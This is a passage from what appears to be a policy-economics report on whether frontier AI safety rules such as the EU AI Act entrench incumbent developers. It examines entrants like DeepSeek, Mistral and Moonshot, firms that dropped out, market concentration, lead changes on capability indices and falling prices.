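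For frontier AI, one could compare places that have a rule with places that don't. This works best for launch dates. In Britain, duties on frontier developers were still only options under discussion when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) appeared in July. Britain also kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so if a model reaches Britain months before it reaches the EU, privacy law probably isn't the reason. The comparison works badly for market entry, because developers sell the same models in many countries. If a company abandons a model because of European law, the model is missing from Britain and the United States too, so comparing either with the EU would show no difference. Developers may also follow the same safety procedures everywhere, which would hide the rule's effect too.

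Thresholds let researchers compare developers just above and just below them. Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a bulge in the number of French firms just below that size and a sharp drop between 49 and 50, while the United States had no such bulge. From the distortion in firm sizes, they estimate that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Ewens and colleagues found that American companies bunched below regulatory thresholds based on the value of their traded shares, but only in years when the rules were in force, which is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching.

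A bulge of firms just below a threshold shows that a rule is costly enough to avoid, but not who gains from it. In France, large firms lost and the main winners were small firms, which escaped the duties and paid lower wages because larger firms were hiring less. A threshold in an AI law could help entrants in the same way. The threshold would entrench incumbents if entrants held back their models to stay below it and left the top of the market to the companies above it.

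There are too few frontier models to form a clear bulge. CSIS counted about 18 above the European threshold in May 2026. Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute many of them used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.3 × 10^24 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, on either side of the European threshold of 10^25. If the GPT-4 estimate were three times too high, or the Llama estimate only half the true figure, that model would belong on the other side of the threshold. Developers also have reasons unrelated to the rules to limit their use of compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, model designs and algorithms can raise capabilities without a larger training run.

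A before-and-after comparison depends on when a rule's effect should begin. Janßen and colleagues predicted that app launches would start to fall before the GDPR applied and that exits would rise only once it did, and their data fit this pattern. They also found that launches fell by about half on both Google's and Apple's stores, and Google's removal of old apps can't explain the drop on Apple's. The total number of apps on Apple's store stayed fairly steady, which is compatible with fewer launches if fewer old apps left as well. The drop on both stores makes an effect on entry more believable than the Play Store figures alone did, although a slowdown across the whole app business could also have caused it.

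The effect of a rule can grow or fade, so a single early measurement can mislead. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 6,387 websites and estimated that the GDPR had reduced weekly visits by 4.9 percent after three months and by 10.0 percent after 18. The losses fell most heavily on the smallest sites and grew with enforcement. By contrast, the change in websites' choice of vendors seen in the first week was mostly temporary.

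### Why timing limits the evidence

No binding frontier safety law applied before August 2025, when the EU's duties began. The closest thing was a US executive order of October 2023, later rescinded, which required registration of models above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Developers that reached the frontier before August 2025 did so without having to comply with such a law, so their success is evidence only about whether the expectation of rules kept companies out.

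Even that is a weak test, because nobody knew what the rules would cost. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the AI Act, came out on July 10, 2025, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). That was about three weeks before the duties began.

By early December 2026, developers had been subject to European duties for only 16 months, California's law for 11 months and possible European fines for four months. A company that reached the frontier in 2026 had probably hired its researchers and ordered its chips a year or two earlier. If the rules discouraged companies from starting in late 2025, the drop in new frontier developers might not show up until 2027 or later.

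Janßen and colleagues faced a similar problem. They often discovered new apps months after launch, so the most recent quarters always seemed to have too few. To correct for this, they counted only the apps they had found within a fixed time after launch. A similar measure for AI could be the share of companies founded in each year that reached the frontier within two years. No company founded since August 2025 has had two years yet.

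### How far should one observation change a view?

If an average of two developers enter the market each year, independently of each other, the number of entrants in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−2, or about 13.5 percent. A year without entrants would therefore occur about once every seven years even if there were no rules, so one such year is weak evidence that rules have kept entrants out.

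A year with no entrants is still some evidence that the entry rate has fallen. If something had halved the normal rate to one entrant a year, the chance of an empty year would be e^−1, or about 37 percent, which is 2.7 times the chance at the normal rate. But an empty year would be just as likely if a chip shortage, rather than a safety rule, had halved the rate. Entrants may also arrive in clusters when investors are enthusiastic, which would make empty years more common than the formula implies.

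More years of data make a drop in entry easier to detect, but only slowly. Over three years, the expected number of entrants is six at the normal rate and three at the halved rate, but there would still be three or fewer 15 percent of the time at the normal rate. Over ten years, the expected numbers are 20 and 10, and there would be 12 or fewer entrants about 4 percent of the time at the normal rate and 79 percent of the time at the halved rate. So it could take a decade to detect even a halving of entry with much confidence, and other evidence would have to show what caused it.

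Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can be used with lobbying too. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.30 to the strong version of the claim, that leading developers seek rules in order to exclude rivals. Most of the incumbents then lobby against a safety bill. This person thinks that the chance of their doing so was 0.4 if the strong version is true, since even a company that wants a barrier may dislike a particular bill, and 0.7 if it's false. The new probability is

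(0.30 × 0.4) ÷ (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.20.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Replacing 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.5 and 0.6 would give a result of 0.26. With the original inputs, the incumbents' opposition to a second bill would lower the result from 0.20 to about 0.12, but only if the two observations were independent. Companies tend to oppose similar bills for similar reasons, so the second observation should count for less.

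### Which results would matter most?

The best evidence for the weak version of the claim would be a well-documented case of a company that had the money, chips and staff to build a frontier model but gave up because of what a rule would cost. Papers written for its board or investors at the time would be more convincing than a public complaint. A single case would show that a rule can deter a capable entrant, but showing a lasting gain for incumbents would require a wider pattern. For example, entry might fall among developers subject to the full duties but hold steady among exempt ones. Or entrants' training runs might cluster just below 10^25 FLOP after August 2025, then grow as soon as regulators raised the threshold. The best evidence for the strong version would be internal documents showing that an incumbent backed a duty because of what it would cost rivals, along with proof that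 the incumbent's lobbying got the duty into law.

The strongest evidence against entrenchment would be several companies that decided to enter after the rules took effect, had no rich parent company and no exemption, and still reached the frontier and launched in Europe as promptly as the incumbents. It would also be hard to argue that the rules had been holding newcomers back if Congress overrode the state laws, or the EU suspended the duties it places on developers, and entry, launches and training runs went on as before for several years.

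## Who has reached the frontier since 2023, and who has dropped out?

At least seven developers have reached the frontier since mid-2023. Four of them, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot, were startups only a few months old at the time. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is an older Chinese startup, and Alibaba and Amazon are large technology companies that built their own models.

One way to measure how close each came is by how much earlier the leaders had reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It takes a model's score on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time, then finds the first public closed model (one that customers can use only through its developer's service) that scored at least as high. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot released the weights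 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

The table's lags in days come from Raschka. Lags with a decimal come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies much the same method to another Artificial Analysis index. Lags marked "about" are rougher because they come from comparing developers' own test results with the first closed model to perform at a similar level.

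| Developer | Founded | First model near the frontier | Lag then | Latest lag | Main funding | Safety rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | About 3 months | Outside the leading three in October 2026 | Elon Musk and outside investors | Seoul commitments (voluntary) |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months | 2.2 months (V4 Pro, at release in April 2026) | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Chinese rules only |
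| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | About 11 months | At least 93 days | Venture capital; ASML, a maker of chip equipment | None binding |
| Moonshot (China) | March 2023 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | About 6 weeks, on math and coding only | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026) | Venture capital; Alibaba | Chinese rules only |
| Z.ai (China) | 2019 | GLM-4, January 2024 | About 10 months | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, mid-2026) | Venture capital, then a stock market listing | Chinese rules only |
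| Alibaba (China) | 1999 | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | About 8 months | At least 93 days for its open models | Its own revenue | Chinese rules only |
| Amazon (US) | 1994 | Nova Pro, December 2024 | About 7 months | 177 days (Ergo, December 3, 2026) | Its own revenue | Seoul commitments (voluntary) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on Raschka's index, so every other open model must be at least 93 days behind. xAI's entry comes from PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of investor Nathan Benaich's annual report. The summary describes the frontier as a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also leaves out Meta, so one of the four incumbents has fallen behind despite any protection the rules gave it.

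Most of the entrants became known by releasing their model weights for free. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models and says there are far more providers of open ones.

The four startups from 2023 took between 10 and 22 months to get near the frontier. The youngest company in the table is DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, two years before the first binding frontier law applied. If newcomers have been shut out since then, rules could explain it only if founders were put off by expecting them. At the pace of the 2023 startups, a company founded in August 2025, when the European duties began, would get near the frontier between June 2026 and June 2027.

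### How many developers have passed the European threshold?

Training compute gives a different list of entrants than capability does. As of June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. They come from 12 developers: the four incumbents, plus xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI also reports that developers announced about two such models a month during 2024.

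The European threshold missed some of the most capable newcomers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon had all reached the frontier by then, but none of them is on that list. Aramco is on it, although hardly anyone regards it as a rival to OpenAI.

The count is also uncertain. Epoch gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they exceed the threshold. Another 22 models might also exceed it. Epoch's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. CSIS's later count was only about 18, which may reflect a stricter standard of evidence.

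The number of developers with full European duties will probably rise. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, and raising it would mostly spare smaller developers.

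### How far behind are the entrants now?

On December 3, 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, before it released the weights. Measured to that date, the lag was only 52 days.

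The choice of index also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (all 53).

Open models do worse in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combines several tests of hacking and defense into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluations for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind.

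Some of the broad measures may overstate the entrants' performance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide. Even with a ten-month gap, the leading entrants would still be within the frontier as defined here, though only narrowly.

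If the rules were holding entrants back, their lag should have grown since August 2025, but the evidence on whether it has is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the gap peaked at almost ten months around December 2024 and has more recently ranged from about two months to three and a half, whereas *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025.

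None of this suggests that entrants are falling steadily behind. But nearly all the leading open models are Chinese, and European and American rules constrain Chinese developers least, so any harm the rules did to newcomers elsewhere would be slow to appear in how far open models trail the frontier.

### What did DeepSeek achieve, and for how much?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its research. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), which keeps computing costs low. It performed about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier.

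R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek built it by training V3 with rewards for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the model learned to reason at length before answering. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, less than half of V3's. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

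Sources disagree about how good R1 was. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts it as an open model that surpassed OpenAI's o1. Raschka's index gives R1 a lag of 130 days, which goes back to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released an early preview of o1, so on that index R1 did no better than the preview. Epoch AI described R1 at the time as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost to use.

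The best-known number from this episode is $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of V3's official training run. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and noted that the result excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

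Outside estimates put DeepSeek's total spending on chips at hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than $5.6 million. A rule costing $20 million would add 4 percent to the cost of entry if entry cost $500 million, but would more than quadruple it if entry cost only $5.6 million.

V3 was also too small for the thresholds that legislators chose. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

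6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Even if both laws had been in force in January 2025, neither would have automatically treated V3 as one of the most capable models, though the European Commission could have designated it as one. The law firm Quinn Emanuel has questioned whether the Commission will keep compute as its main measure, given cases like this one.

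### Is Mistral still at the frontier?

Mistral is a more relevant case than DeepSeek because it is based in Paris and subject to the European rules. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta helped found it in April 2023, and within about two months it had raised €105 million. Its first models were small and open. Mistral Large, a closed model released in February 2024, came second on Mistral's own tests to GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. Epoch estimates that Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train that model and about twice as much for Mistral Large 2 that July, so both were already in the range that the AI Act would cover.

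After that, Mistral fell back while the leaders scaled up and trained their models to reason. The company more or less conceded this when it previewed Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and presented the model as a move back toward the open-weight frontier (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and Mistral trained it from scratch over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers.

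Mistral planned to hold back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks while developers, security specialists and government authorities tested the model. Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 29, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that Mistral also used the time for further training, which raised the model's coding and cyber defense scores. The testing period delayed the open release, but paying customers could use the preview in the meantime.

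Whether Large 4 belongs to the frontier depends on how far one trusts Mistral's own account. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's claim that Large 4 is the best open model built in the West. Mistral also claims that it leads all open models in coding. If the coding claim is right, Large 4 is only a few months behind the closed leaders in that field. But the frontier here requires a broad measure, and on Raschka's index Large 4 is at least three months behind. It is probably still within a year of the leaders, but a six-month cutoff would make its place at the frontier much harder to judge.

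Large 4 almost certainly exceeds the European compute threshold. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 35 percent of that speed, two months of training would use about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral launched the model after August 2, 2025, so it doesn't qualify for the transition period that Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes for older models, and the Commission already had the power to fine Mistral.

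Mistral is an entrant subject to the full European duties, with no rich parent company, and it still trained and released its largest model. This is some of the best evidence so far that the duties don't shut newcomers out. But it is a single case, and Mistral had unusual help. ASML, Europe's most valuable chip-equipment company, invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025, and many European customers want a supplier that isn't American. Mistral was also well established before the duties began. A startup that had to plan for them from its first day might decide differently.

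### Who dropped out, and why?

Three companies that set out to build leading models gave up within six months of one another in 2024.

| Developer | Founded | Money raised | What happened | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | 2022 | About $1.5 billion | In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and licensed its models | A turn from its own chatbot to selling AI to businesses |
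| Adept (US) | 2022 | About $415 million | In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team, and licensed its technology | Building its own general models would have meant too much time spent on raising money |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | 2019 | Over $500 million announced in 2023, including grants and orders | In September 2024 it turned to software that helps organizations use AI models | A European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment |

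Only Inflection had come near the frontier. It reported using 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and in March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the compute. Less than two weeks later, its founders were leaving for Microsoft. The company could evidently build a strong model, but few people were paying for its chatbot.

All three left before any binding frontier law applied, and they gave commercial reasons. Regulation might plausibly have played a part only in Aleph Alpha's case, because the AI Act had entered into force a month before the company changed course. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away, and Aleph Alpha's models were well below the systemic-risk threshold. If the Act had contributed, the founder would also have had little reason to hide that from investors, because it could have partly excused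 the retreat.

Microsoft and Amazon, the main backers of OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, hired the staff of Inflection and Adept respectively. Talent therefore moved from independent startups to the leading developers' main backers, and safety rules did not contribute to the move.

### Does DeepSeek refute the entrenchment claim?

DeepSeek, a startup funded by a hedge fund, came within about four months of OpenAI with its R1 model, which shows that the leaders of 2023 weren't the only companies able to build such models. Some argue that R1 also shows safety rules can't have closed the frontier, but it is poor evidence about the European and American rules because it was released before any of the binding ones applied.

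A Chinese company is largely outside these rules, so its example shows little about how they affect the companies inside them. Chinese developers also seem to have skipped some of the safety work that the rules are meant to encourage, which would make them weak evidence of how burdensome that work is. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

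However, Chinese developers have been regulated too. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In practice, this is closer to a license than anything in force in the EU or the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all completed it. The requirement mainly concerns political content, so complying may cost less than testing for biological risks. These companies also had a home market without OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have been worth more to them than what they spent on registration.

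The reply also creates a problem for the entrenchment claim, because a rule that doesn't reach Chinese developers can't protect incumbents from them. Suppose European duties stopped a startup in Berlin from building a frontier model. Anthropic would still face Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and some of the customers the startup would have won would go to Moonshot. Incumbents would therefore gain less from the startup's absence, though the startup would be no better off.

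How much less depends on whether customers can and will use Chinese models. Some governments and companies won't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Such a ban would help the American incumbents far more than any disclosure rule in force today.

Chinese developers aren't formally exempt in Europe either, because the AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market. If Kimi K3.1 Pro took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Moonshot has the same duties for it as Mistral has for Large 4. The Commission can fine a developer or ask it to withdraw a model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe. If the Commission enforces the duties against Mistral but not Moonshot, the rule will have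 favored one entrant over another.

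## How concentrated is the frontier market, and does the lead change hands?

A newcomer can reach the frontier and still win few customers. In one survey, the four incumbents still accounted for 86 percent of business use of language models in mid-2025, two years after the founding of xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot. No entrant has held the top score on Epoch AI's main index for comparing models. But the incumbents have taken customers and the lead from one another, and an entrant has overtaken two of them on that index.

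### Measuring concentration

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of their squared shares) is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm contributes more than half of this total. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

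If a newcomer took 10 points of market share from the largest firm, the index would fall to 2,400. But if the second-largest firm took those 10 points, the top two would swap places and the index would stay at 3,000. The lead can therefore keep changing hands while the market remains just as concentrated.

### Which market?

The business market became less concentrated between 2023 and mid-2025 but was still highly concentrated, according to estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures (2025) put OpenAI's share at 50 percent at the end of 2023, and an earlier Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024) put Anthropic's 2023 share at 12 percent. The squares of those two shares add up to 2,644, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at least that high. For mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated shares of 32 percent for Anthropic, 25 for OpenAI,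 20 for Google, 9 for Meta and 1 for DeepSeek. The squares of those shares add up to 2,131, and the remaining 13 percent could add at most 169, so the index was between about 2,130 and 2,300.

These shares are shakier than they look. They measure how much companies use each developer's models, not how much they spend, and they come from a survey of 150 technical leaders, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). If each respondent used only one developer, the standard error on Anthropic's seven-point lead would be about six points. (Many companies use several, which would make the estimate more precise.)

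The market was also growing so fast that a developer could lose market share and still sell far more. Menlo estimated that business spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion in mid-2025. If each developer's share of spending had matched its share of usage, OpenAI's sales would have grown from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while its share fell from 34 percent to 25 percent.

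A survey by a16z, which also invests in AI companies, found something very different. OpenAI received about 56 percent of business spending on models, which alone would put the index above 3,100. The results may differ partly because a16z measured spending instead of usage, and partly because the two firms surveyed different companies. Both found that Anthropic was gaining at OpenAI's expense. a16z also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic. So at least 40 percent or so used both, and a company that already buys from two developers can move its spending between them fairly easily.

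Among consumers, OpenAI and Google are far ahead. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These are the companies' own numbers, and they don't translate into market shares, because a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count would miss, and many people use both companies' products.

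Revenue comparisons depend on how developers count sales through partners. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but Axios later reported that it counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does with its own. If a rival had revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI's share of their combined revenue would be 50 percent using the lower figure and 58 percent using the higher one.

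Training compute may limit who can enter the market, but it is a poor guide to which developer leads. An entrant, xAI, ranks first in estimated training compute for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, more than seven times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 and over 20 times the usual estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures speculative. GPT-5 scored about three points higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months later with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute.

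Shares of tokens served would mislead in another way, because a model that reasons at length processes more tokens to do the same job. Its developer's share would rise even if customers got no more benefit from the model.

### Who has held the lead?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. The table shows each time the top score passed from one company to another, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026.

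| Company in the lead | Period | Record-setting models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 – February 29, 2024 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29 – April 9, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9 – June 20, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20 – September 12, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 – March 31, 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
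| Google | March 31 – April 16, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16 – November 18, 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | November 18 – December 11, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 – June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9 – September 1, 2026 (end of data) | Claude Fable 5 | 84 |

OpenAI held the record for 80 percent of this time, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3. The lead then moved twice more in the autumn, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight days later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

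The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. That figure counts every new record-holding model in the table after GPT-4, including eight cases where OpenAI replaced its own model. The median model has held the lead for about seven weeks, partly because developers now release models more often. The website Globaia, which charts a later version of Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between companies from March 2023 to November 2026.

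Some of these changes in the lead are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, by only 0.3 points, when the margin of error on each score was several points. An earlier version of Epoch AI's scores put GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Fable 5 in June 2026. With that ordering, OpenAI would have led for 87 percent of the period in the table. Bogaart and colleagues estimate only a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

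An entrant came closest to the record in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 against 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro. That gap is well within the margin of error, so Grok 4 may have been the best model in the world for the four weeks until GPT-5 came out.

Below first place, entrants have displaced incumbents more clearly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored 157, higher than any Google or Meta model at the time, though Google had nearly caught up a month later. On a second index, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Kimi K3 third overall and reported that six developers had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. The count is weaker evidence than the ranking, because more developers will pass any fixed score as the technology improves. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively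 to benchmarks, so Kimi K3's real position may have been lower.

### What do falling prices show?

Competition among developers should push prices down, and prices have fallen fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the rate of decline at four times that of DNA sequencing and 18 times that of lithium batteries.

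Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models. A typical model's price fell only about 10 percent a year while it stayed on sale. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and always switches to the cheapest model that has it. Zhu's figures cover the market more broadly and give much weaker support to the idea that competition is driving prices down.

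Even a 13-fold fall in price could happen under a monopoly. Suppose a single company sells all the AI there is, each task costs it $1.30, and it loses about 2 percent of its sales whenever it raises the price by 1 percent. Its most profitable price is then twice its cost, or $2.60. If better technology cuts the cost to 10 cents, its most profitable price falls to 20 cents. Under perfect competition the price would also fall 13-fold, from $1.30 to 10 cents, but customers would pay half as much as under the monopoly, both before and after the fall.

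Detecting market power requires comparing prices with costs, and OpenAI's overall losses don't rule it out. The company reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would be unusual for a secure monopolist. But the loss includes research and the training of future models, so OpenAI could be earning a large margin on each answer it sells. A company might also accept losses now because it expects to have fewer rivals later.

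Prices for old capabilities are a particularly poor test of market power, because those capabilities have the most suppliers. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and argued that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stayed at the same level of capability. It would have to keep improving them or offer something else, such as better integration with other software. Any market power an incumbent has would therefore be greatest in the months before others catch up.

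The economist Alex Tabarrok draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same price data. He argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because frontier developers are also cutting the cost of older capabilities. Roodman's example fits this, since the company that undercut o3 was OpenAI itself. An entrant offering last year's performance at a low price may find that an incumbent already sells it for less. In that case, the incumbents' efficiency would make the frontier harder to enter, rather than safety rules.

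### Did anything change once the rules applied?

Menlo's figures all date from before August 2025, when the EU's duties began. The four incumbents already held 86 percent of business use without any binding frontier safety law, so finding the same share in 2027 would not be evidence that the rules had entrenched them. In that period, OpenAI lost half its share, Anthropic gained 20 percentage points, and DeepSeek reached only 1 percent. Most of the visible movement was between incumbents, and safety rules weren't holding the entrants back.

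In the 2024 Menlo report that Willison quotes, 46 percent of organizations that switched models cited security and safety as a reason, slightly more than cited price or performance. If established developers benefit from looking safer, some of that benefit existed before the law required anything of them.

Competition for first place has continued at about the same pace. The record moved between companies six times in the 29 months before the European duties began and three times in the next 13, not counting the two changes that autumn. An incumbent took the record each time, so this pace doesn't measure how newcomers have fared.

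The gap between the record and the best entrant is more relevant, and it did widen. Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind in July 2025, but over the following 13 months no entrant's model came within four points of the record at release. Four points is about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A rule that held entrants back would produce this pattern. However, the gap opened when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began, and OpenAI must have trained it before then. Grok 4 was also unusually close to the record. DeepSeek's R1 had been three points behind in January 2025 and xAI's Grok 3 more than five points behind in April, so the later gaps look like a return to normal.

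Worldwide figures can't separate the effect of European rules from everything else that changed after August 2025. Market shares measured the same way every year for the EU and for Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, would be far more useful.

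## What do the EU's rules cost a developer?

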